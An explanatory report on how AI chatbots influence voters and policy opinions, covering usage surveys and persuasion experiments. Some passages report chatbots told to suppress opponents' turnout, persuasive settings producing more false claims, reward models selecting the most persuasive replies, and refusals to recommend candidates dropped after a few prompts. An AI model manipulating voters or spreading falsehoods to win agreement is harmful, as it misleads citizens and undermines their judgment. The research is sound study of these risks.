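# How AI systems that explain themselves to citizens shape votes and policy preferences

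## What does it mean for an AI to explain itself to voters?

Voters have begun to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates and sometimes to choose between them. Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going over his ballot for the 2026 US midterm elections with OpenAI's ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* reproduces parts of the conversation. Johnson asked for a list of every race, described his politics (he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement) and then raised issues one at a time. ChatGPT responded that it shouldn't tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. On immigration, its answer listed several positions for Senator Shelley Moore Capito and almost none for her opponent, Rachel Fetty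 Anderson. It explained that Fetty Anderson had less public material on the subject and that filling the gap with standard Democratic positions would have meant guessing.

In a direct explanation, an AI system gives a citizen its reasons for a political claim or recommendation, and no journalist, official or party reviews them first. A party may still own the chatbot and write its instructions.

The word "explain" can mislead here, because Johnson received reasons for a claim, which he could check against Capito's record, but not an account of the computation that produced the answer. The stated reasons may not reflect that computation. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer.

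ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training, much of it on human ratings of sample answers, teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. A model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the user's questions, the earlier replies, and any instructions from the operator that the user can't see. Because the training text includes arguments for nearly every political position, the model can usually produce a competent case for whichever one the instructions name.

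An AI model can argue for whichever side it is told to, and experimenters rely on this. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instructed one of OpenAI's models to support a randomly chosen side, which matched the participant's own view half the time. The Spokesman-Review reported that other researchers took versions of ordinary commercial chatbots and instructed them to persuade. A barrister can argue either side too, but the court knows who hired the barrister. A voter reading a chatbot's explanation may not know what instructions the chatbot was given, and fluent writing is poor evidence that the position is right.

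### Who chooses the goal

It therefore matters a good deal who decided what the conversation is for. Four settings recur in research and public debate, and they differ mainly in who made that decision.

With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, the voter sets the goal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude first refused. She then asked for well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and explained that she wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the second round of the mayoral race. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the city councillor Nithya Raman as a way to achieve this, and gave its reasons.

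The developer also influences what voters are told, because it trains the model to refuse some questions. How firmly the model refuses depends heavily on how the question is asked. For *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent fixed questions through 160 ChatGPT users' own accounts before the midterms. Each question named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. Of 576 answers, 2 named a candidate. A week after the election, with the questions in the past tense, 34 of 616 did.

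Longer conversations gave different results. Reporters for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) posed as voters in New York and tried five chatbots. All five refused at first, but four listed candidates within two or three prompts, after the reporters said they were in a hurry. Researchers at Yale let about 2,500 regular chatbot users talk to the systems in their own way. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* (2026), once users had shared their political views and asked for a recommendation, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The Princeton and Yale figures probably differ because Princeton measured replies to a scripted question, while Yale measured how open conversations ended. Taylor's and Johnson's conversations look more like the Yale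 ones.

A model can also favor one party when the voter has told it nothing about their own views. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor, used the developers' interface to make two models name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 congressional and governor's races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that the model from Elon Musk's company picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, OpenAI's picked Democrats in 97%, and the two agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. The consumer versions of both refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that ordinary users never face the forced choice. That is a reasonable objection to treating the percentages as a description of what voters see, but the same leaning could still affect which facts a chatbot selects when nobody forces it to pick a candidate.

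A campaign's chatbot is simpler in this respect because the campaign sets its goal, which is to win. In July 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer described such chatbots as something researchers and AI companies were already envisioning. Campaigns can also influence what general chatbots say without building their own. NPR describes campaigns and influence operations writing web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat. A voter in Johnson's position may then be reading a campaign's argument in what looks like a neutral researcher's summary.

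The third setting is a chatbot that draws only on official or vetted information. A public body or nonpartisan group sets the goal of informing voters and enforces it by choosing the documents the system may use. The closest tested example is a voter guide for the 2024 US election. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a test of the guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools would ideally draw on a curated and verified database, not the whole internet. However, whoever chooses the documents also decides what voters can learn from the chatbot.

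The line between general and official-information chatbots is also unclear, since ChatGPT, a general chatbot, behaved partly like an official-information one for a few weeks. Before the midterms, OpenAI connected it to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. Princeton CITP found that ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice before the election, and in none a week later.

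In the last setting, the AI writes policy proposals. Suppose a city asks a model to draft a housing plan, then puts that plan to residents, with the model's reasons, alongside the plan its own planning department recommends. Here the AI has written one of the options, rather than helping voters choose among options written by people. Somebody still told the model what the plan should achieve and within what budget, but the label "written by AI" can easily hide that person's role.

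### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 American adults surveyed in mid-October 2026 said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of these users, 76% wanted to know where candidates stand, and 71% wanted to know whether something they had heard was accurate. Four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

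Use of chatbots for elections looks similar or slightly higher in Scotland. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the week before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election for *From chatbots to the ballotbox*. About 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, while 7% had used one to help decide their vote, rising to 13% among 16- to 24-year-olds. Users mostly gave practical reasons, especially speed.

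An older figure that still circulates widely comes from Luettgau and colleagues, who surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% said they had used them to research current affairs or political issues before the vote, which is 13% of the full sample. The researchers write "as many as" 13%, and the caution is justified because only 9% named AI chatbots when asked separately about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks.

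The 20% found in a 2026 poll by the think tank Demos does not show growth from this 13%, because the Demos question, as Local Government Lawyer (2026) reports it, covered a wider category, "an AI chatbot or AI search". Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) gives the sample as 2,005 UK adults. Stated plans are also an unreliable guide to actual use. According to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of US registered voters in May 2026 intended to seek political information from chatbots. That is nearly double the share of adults who told Pew in October that they were doing so, though the two polls sampled different populations and asked different questions. In the Yale study, a higher share of participants, 36%, asked for help in choosing a candidate, but the study was about elections and recruited only people who use chatbots every week.

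Using chatbots for news in general is similarly common. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of US adults get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of 48 markets found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10%, according to a University of Oxford summary.

Researchers can check what people say about themselves against usage records. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) analyses data that Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about a fifth relative to states that voted later.

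The 3% and Pew's 40% are shares of different things. Pew counted people who use chatbots for an election, in the last weeks before it. The Claude figure is a share of conversations on all political subjects, mostly far from any vote, and each conversation is classified only by the main thing it produced. A table comparing two candidates is classified as analysis even if the user then bases their vote on it. Current evidence suggests that a small minority of voters take voting advice from chatbots. If that advice changes votes, it could affect the result of a close race.

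### How experiments measure a change of mind

Surveys can't settle whether talking to a chatbot changes how people vote, because people who consult one differ from people who don't. Someone who voted for Becerra after talking to Claude might have voted for Becerra anyway. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they randomly assign who talks to what.

Scientific American describes a prominent study with a typical design. Participants rated their preference between the 2024 presidential candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and then rated their preference again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age, stubbornness and every other trait, so any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance, and a large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation.

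A before-and-after change on its own proves little. Ratings drift when people answer the same question twice, and ten minutes of typing about anything may put someone in a more agreeable mood. Many studies therefore include an active control, a comparison group that also talks to a chatbot, but about a neutral subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. Suppose support for a candidate rises from 50 to 54 among people who talked to the persuading chatbot, and from 50 to 51 in the active control. Then

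effect = (54 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 3 points.

Researchers often get the same quantity from a regression that adjusts for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise. Luettgau and colleagues, who compared chatbots with internet search, used a seven-point scale instead of the 100-point scale.

An average shift of three points on such a scale can come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 3% of people changed their vote. A voter who goes from 49 to 52 may change their vote, but one who goes from 20 to 23 will vote as before.

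These results are also hard to apply to the situation on Johnson's porch. The experiment's chatbot was instructed to persuade participants, so it resembles a campaign's chatbot far more than a general one, and the participants didn't seek out the conversation. We can't tell from this design whether someone who seeks advice on an obscure county race would be swayed more or less than a paid participant is on Harris and Trump. That person may have no firm opinion and be swayed more, or may have a clear idea of what to look for and be swayed less.

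### When officials have a view of their own

In many votes, citizens get advice from official recommendations as well as from chatbots. An official recommendation is the position that a government, parliament or public expert body advises voters to take on a proposal. A well-established example is the booklet that the Swiss government sends voters before a federal referendum, which explains each proposal and includes the recommendation of the government and parliament. The booklet goes further than official information such as a polling-place listing from Democracy Works, because it advises citizens to vote yes or no, and the advice comes from a body they can name and later vote out.

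This leaves three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. Experiments like those above can measure whether direct explanation changes opinion, by how much and for how long.

It is harder to judge whether the movement is good, because a three-point effect looks the same in the data whether the chatbot gave people true, relevant facts they had lacked or wore them down with invented ones. The first would be rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with evidence and argument that they can examine and reject. The second looks more like manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, although philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative.

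The remaining question is why a voter who has seen both an AI's proposal and an official recommendation sides with the AI. The voter may think the AI's proposal is better, distrust the officials, or believe that a machine has no interests of its own, a belief the four settings give some reason to doubt. A ballot doesn't record which of these motives led to the choice, yet they have different implications for whether citizens would accept the AI's plan as a legitimate decision, meaning one that an acceptable body made in an acceptable way.

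## How far can a conversation with an AI move a vote or a policy view?

In the best-known experiment on voting, a short conversation with a chatbot moved Americans' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by two or three points on a 100-point scale. British experiments on policy questions found larger effects, around ten points on average. Chatbots have also persuaded people to sign real petitions. More than half of the change in opinion disappeared within a month, and most of the rest within ten months. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots, but few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

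### Elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in three national elections and one state ballot measure. For the American election, they recruited 2,306 people in late August and early September 2024. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump and focused on either the candidate's policies or personality. The chatbot also tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

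The average shift was 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published with the study. Conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about personality, and opponents of the candidate moved more than supporters. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now.

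These effects are small, but those of political advertising are usually smaller. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. 404 Media describes the 3.9 points as four times the effect of video ads from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. That comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage, because 3.9 is the result for the more effective bot on the people it moved most. A conversation also takes more of a voter's time than an ad. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the average effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

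The chatbots had less room to change the preferences of people who already supported the candidate, but they did make these supporters more inclined to vote. Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100%. Trump supporters' answers rose by 2.6 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump bot, and Harris supporters' answers rose by 2.4 points after one with the pro-Harris bot. At least half of these supporters had said 100% at the start, so their answers couldn't rise. Among Harris supporters who had started below 100%, those who talked to the pro-Harris bot ended about 5 points above those who talked to the pro-Trump bot. The difference was half a point among those who had started at 100%.

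The pro-Trump and pro-Harris bots each tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but neither group was less likely to vote after the conversation.

Lin and colleagues found larger shifts, of about ten points, in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before that year's presidential election. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai also describe that effect as reaching double digits.

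A likely reason is that Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by September 2024, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Few people have settled views on a psychedelics measure. The researchers also found that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable, which fits this explanation. However, the experiments also differed in country, date and AI models, so the comparison can't prove that familiarity with the choice made the difference.

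In Canada, neither bot significantly raised its own supporters' stated likelihood of voting. Among Mark Carney's supporters who talked to the pro-Carney bot, that likelihood rose by 5.4 points for those who had started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points for those who had started at 100%. The bot may have had a real effect on hesitant voters, but the same pattern could arise without one, because people's answers vary a little each time they are asked and someone who starts at 100% cannot go higher.

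### What 3.9 points means in votes

The 3.9 points are an average shift on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump, not the percentage of Trump voters who changed sides. If every likely Trump voter moved exactly 3.9 points towards Harris, only those who started between 50 and 53.9 would cross the middle. They could be 2% of likely Trump voters, or 8%.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, which is a more direct measure of switching. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people who had said they would not vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris bot. The equivalent figure for Trump and the pro-Trump bot was one in 35.

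Those rates exclude everyone who already planned to vote for the bot's candidate. Among all participants, Lin and colleagues found that the share planning to vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, or about one person in 47. The share planning to vote for Trump rose by 1.41 points after the pro-Trump conversation, or about one in 71. These figures are consistent with the earlier rates if roughly half of the participants did not initially plan to vote for the bot's candidate.

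Some of the people who changed their answer probably hadn't switched candidates. The gain was about as large among a candidate's own supporters as among opponents, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the bots won over some opponents and persuaded some half-committed supporters to vote. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which moves the margin by two, whereas a supporter who decides to vote moves it by one.

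The American vote-choice analysis is also weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. On the same question in Canada, Carney gained 5.0 percentage points, and his rival Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2 when the bot was free to use facts and evidence. Briefly reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland said they would change their vote.

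### Opinions on policy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025), is the largest study of AI persuasion so far and concerns policy opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

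The effect averaged 9.4 points across all the conditions tested, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the position at the start. It varied considerably by model. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points and a version released seven months later moved them 11.8, so an update can change a chatbot's influence even though its name stays the same.

The study's most quoted figures are higher, at 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who disagreed. These are estimates for a chatbot that combines the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal information. To avoid selecting conditions that had done well only by chance, the researchers chose the best combination with one part of the data and estimated its effect with another. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined campaign could have achieved with the models of early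 2025 if people were willing to listen, but not to the effect of a typical conversation. The same settings also produced more false claims.

Two differences may explain why these effects are so much larger than the two or three points for Harris and Trump. Participants had probably never thought much about many of the 707 positions, and the conversations were longer, averaging seven exchanges instead of three. The Massachusetts result suggests that the subject of the conversations matters more than their length, since those conversations came from the same research project as the American election ones and moved people several times as far.

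Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI instead of talking to it. The message alone moved people 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when the larger GPT-4.5 did. Conversation added about 3 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

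The British study's result is probably the better guide, because the study was much larger and a difference of three points is easy to miss in a small sample. But the research teams overlap. Rand is a senior author on both the Nature and the Science papers, Hause Lin worked on both, and Kobi Hackenburg led the Science study and two later ones on experts and petitions. Argyle's team is separate. Agreement among the four main studies is therefore less reassuring than it would be from four independent teams. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science on the first two papers, describes AI as effectively but not extraordinarily persuasive.

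### Against people who are good at persuading

A ten-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could achieve in the same situation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. Participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either an AI or a human who was trying just as hard to convince them, and they weren't told which. The study used an active control group.

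The researchers sought strong opponents for the AI. They ran a four-round online tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

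| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters improved slightly, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

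Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. This conversion rate is far higher than one voter in 21, but it would be a mistake to apply it to elections, because coming to mildly favour a policy is easier than changing your mind about who should be president.

The format suited the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, where they can build rapport, but here they had to type to strangers. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The study shows that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, but not how it would do against a canvasser on the doorstep.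 The comparison is still fair for text campaigning, which is a large part of modern campaigns.

### From opinions to actions

Changing a voter's mind doesn't help a politician if the voter then stays home. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act, using real petitions from British campaign groups on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. An AI instructed to win a signature talked with each participant for about seven minutes. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

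In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with an active control. In the second, with 9,950 responses in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. These are percentages of people, not shifts on an opinion scale, so the second result amounts to about one extra signature for every five conversations.

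The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to produce action, and it's hard to say which of these explains the increase. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because one set, which told the AI to supply facts about the issue, was used in both experiments and its effect still rose from about 12 points to 16.

The conversations increased donations too, though not by much. In the first experiment, participants who talked to the persuading AI gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the petition's sponsor. The study of expert persuaders found a larger effect when fundraising was the only aim. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, even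 though their firm had collected for that charity for seven years.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the AI's instructions changed opinions and how many petition signatures they produced. This held across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, though with so few to compare, they could have missed a moderate relationship. The effect on opinions came mainly from people who didn't yet support the petition, and the effect on signatures came mainly from people who already did.

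In the American election experiment, preferences similarly shifted mostly among opponents, while the intention to vote rose among supporters. Together, the results suggest that AI can help a campaign both by winning people over and by getting its own supporters to act. Studies that measure only opinions miss the second effect, which may be easier to achieve.

### How long the effects last

About a third of the effect in the election experiments remained when Lin and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the Science study, 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month.

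The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, there was no sign that either the AI or the canvassers had affected donations. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, but the decline is too large for that to matter much.

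Opinions seem to revert quickly at first and then more slowly. About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, but almost none would have if people had kept losing about 60% of the remaining effect every month. This is only a rough inference, because the monthly and ten-month figures come from different experiments. If it's right, a conversation in the last week of a campaign has several times as much effect on election day as the same conversation in spring. None of the studies tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, which is an important gap because people who use chatbots tend to go back to them.

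### Would this happen outside a paid survey?

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. A participant who has agreed to discuss housing policy for ten minutes gives the chatbot more attention than any campaign can count on. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, especially in the election experiments, where everyone knew what the AI was trying to do. Finally, most of the results are answers to survey questions, which people can change without consequence.

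The researchers have decent replies to parts of this criticism. Some participants still held their changed opinions months later, which they would have had no reason to do if they were merely being polite. Signing a petition under your own name and giving up part of your bonus are real actions, though small ones. In the Science study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them seem to have found the conversation interesting. The participants in that study weren't representative of the British population, but weighting the results by age, sex and education made almost no difference.

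Staying in a conversation is different from starting one, so I don't think these replies deal with the problem of attention, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Vargiu and Nai also note that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. A voter might talk to one side's chatbot and then the other's, and the two effects could largely cancel out. In the experiments, each conversation had only one persuader.

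None of the four main studies compared what people said with turnout records or ballots, so they don't show effects on real votes either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher than a £1 donation, and they suggest that future research look at decisions such as choosing a candidate.

### From texts sent to votes changed

Campaign figures give some idea of how much the problem of attention matters. Vector Political, an American company, runs AI systems that text with voters for campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives the company's own totals as over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

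More people than that reply. A partner at the company said in July that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). At those rates, 3 million recipients would produce 15,000 to 60,000 long exchanges. The 35,000 "conversations" fall within that range, so the company may be counting only the longer ones.

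How many votes could 35,000 conversations change? One in 25 is a convenient rate to start from because it lies between the two American results, one in 21 and one in 35. Then

35,000 ÷ 25 = 1,400 people,

and 1,400 ÷ 3,000,000 is just under 0.05% of the texts sent.

This calculation probably overstates the chatbot's effect because it applies the rate of one in 25 to everybody. Both American rates apply only to people who hadn't planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, and the people who answer a candidate's texts probably include many who already support that candidate. The table shows how much the result depends on which people the rate is applied to.

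| Assumption | Votes gained | Share of texts sent |
|---|---|---|
| One in 25 of everyone changes their vote | 1,400 | 0.047% |
| Half are not yet supporters, and one in 25 of those changes | 700 | 0.023% |
| Everyone responds like participants who met the pro-Harris bot (+2.13 points) | about 750 | 0.025% |
| Everyone responds like participants who met the pro-Trump bot (+1.41 points) | about 490 | 0.016% |
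| One in ten changes, as in Canada and Poland | 3,500 | 0.12% |

Every row also assumes that each conversation is with a different person and that the AI is trying to persuade them. CBS News reports that the bots mostly record what voters care about and try to change minds only in some cases, so the real number of persuasive conversations is lower. Every row also assumes that people who answer a text are as persuadable as paid participants. They could be more persuadable, since people who reply to a campaign may be unusually open to it, or less, since they may just want to complain.

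The rows also count a stated change of mind as a changed vote. If people changed back as quickly as the opinion shifts faded in the experiments, only about 470 of the 1,400 would be left after a month. The last column assumes every text went to a different voter. Campaigns often text the same people repeatedly, and if each person received three texts, 1,400 would be 0.14% of the people contacted.

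On any of these assumptions, the number of votes is small relative to the number of texts. A few hundred votes could still change the result of one close local election, but Vector Political's total covers all of its clients, and votes spread across many races will rarely change a result. Sending more texts is cheap, but their effect is limited by the number of people willing to answer, which a more persuasive model doesn't increase. This limit doesn't apply to voters who open ChatGPT to ask about their ballot, because they start the conversation themselves, though the chatbot usually has no instructions to favour a candidate.

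A field experiment could replace most of these assumptions with evidence, but the obvious design would be hard to carry out. Suppose a campaign chose at random who received its texts and then compared how the two groups voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two shares near one half, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs roughly

n = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people.

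If texting changes the votes of only 0.047% of recipients, d is 0.00047 and n is about 18 million. Nearly everyone in the experiment would have ignored the texts, and the variation in their votes would make the effect on the few who replied hard to detect.

A better design would randomly assign people only after they replied, either to an AI that tried to persuade them or to one that talked about something neutral. If one in 25 of these people switched, d would be 0.04 and each group would need about 2,450 people. American turnout records show whether a person voted but not for whom, so the researchers would still have to ask people afterwards which candidate they chose. But they wouldn't need a larger campaign, since Vector Political's 35,000 conversations would have been enough to run this experiment seven times.

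## Why do these conversations persuade, and are the facts in them true?

Chatbots change political opinions mainly by making many factual claims. Most of these claims are true, but the most persuasive chatbots also make more false ones, and the people who talk to them rarely notice.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Science study of British policy opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the participant, and measured how much each added to its persuasive effect.

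### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in size, measured by the computation used in initial training, was associated with a rise of about 1.6 points in the persuasive effect. When researchers gave the same conversational training to open models, which anyone can download and modify, the rise was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference.

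The changes developers make after a model's initial training seem to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. The two versions of GPT-4o in the study are probably the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. The researchers estimate that a model would need over 100 times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 to gain that much from size alone. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the versions.

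Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to persuade. They first trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. This added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

They had more success with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which reply will persuade. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It learned to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how persuaded the participant would be.

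Suppose a participant objects that nuclear power stations cost too much. The persuading model drafts at least 12 replies, which might include a comparison of electricity prices in two countries, a concession on cost followed by an argument about carbon emissions, and a story about an engineer. The reward model scores every draft, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. This repeats after the participant's next message. The whole gain comes from selecting among drafts, because the persuading model doesn't learn during the conversation.

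This selection added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models but only 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent drafts, so choosing the best of 12 gains little. In a preprint of the study, they report that the method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the earlier version of GPT-4o. Many small open models can run on a laptop, so a campaign that commercial developers refused to serve could build a comparably persuasive model itself.

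Giving models personal information about participants made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and others also used nine further details, such as age, party and ideology. The gain was much smaller than the publicity around Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy known for its claims about targeting individual voters, would suggest. Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, even a chatbot given no personal information reads and answers what a participant types, so these comparisons measure only the value of knowing more than what comes up in the conversation.

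The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to tell stories, cite what similar people think, connect the position to the participant's moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although they may work better for humans, who can more credibly claim to share a feeling.

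| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.5 |
| Open models imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reward model picks replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
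| Instruction to use facts instead of the basic one | 2.3 |

### Counting the claims

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to raise their information density, the number of checkable factual claims they made per conversation. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect between all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

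A rough calculation shows how far the number of claims can explain the results. The chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would add

(22.5 − 5.6) × 0.3 = 5.1 points,

which is most of the 6.5-point difference between that chatbot's effect and the average.

The number of claims explains a good deal of the persuasive effect, but little of what the reward model added. With open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. By the same calculation, those should have added about 0.35 points to the effect, but it rose by 2.3. The reward model must have been selecting mainly for something else, perhaps claims more relevant to what the participant had just said.

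It's also hard to be sure from these comparisons that the claims themselves persuade people, because telling a chatbot to use facts may also change its tone and the length of its replies. Removing the facts is a more direct test.

### Chatbots with fewer facts

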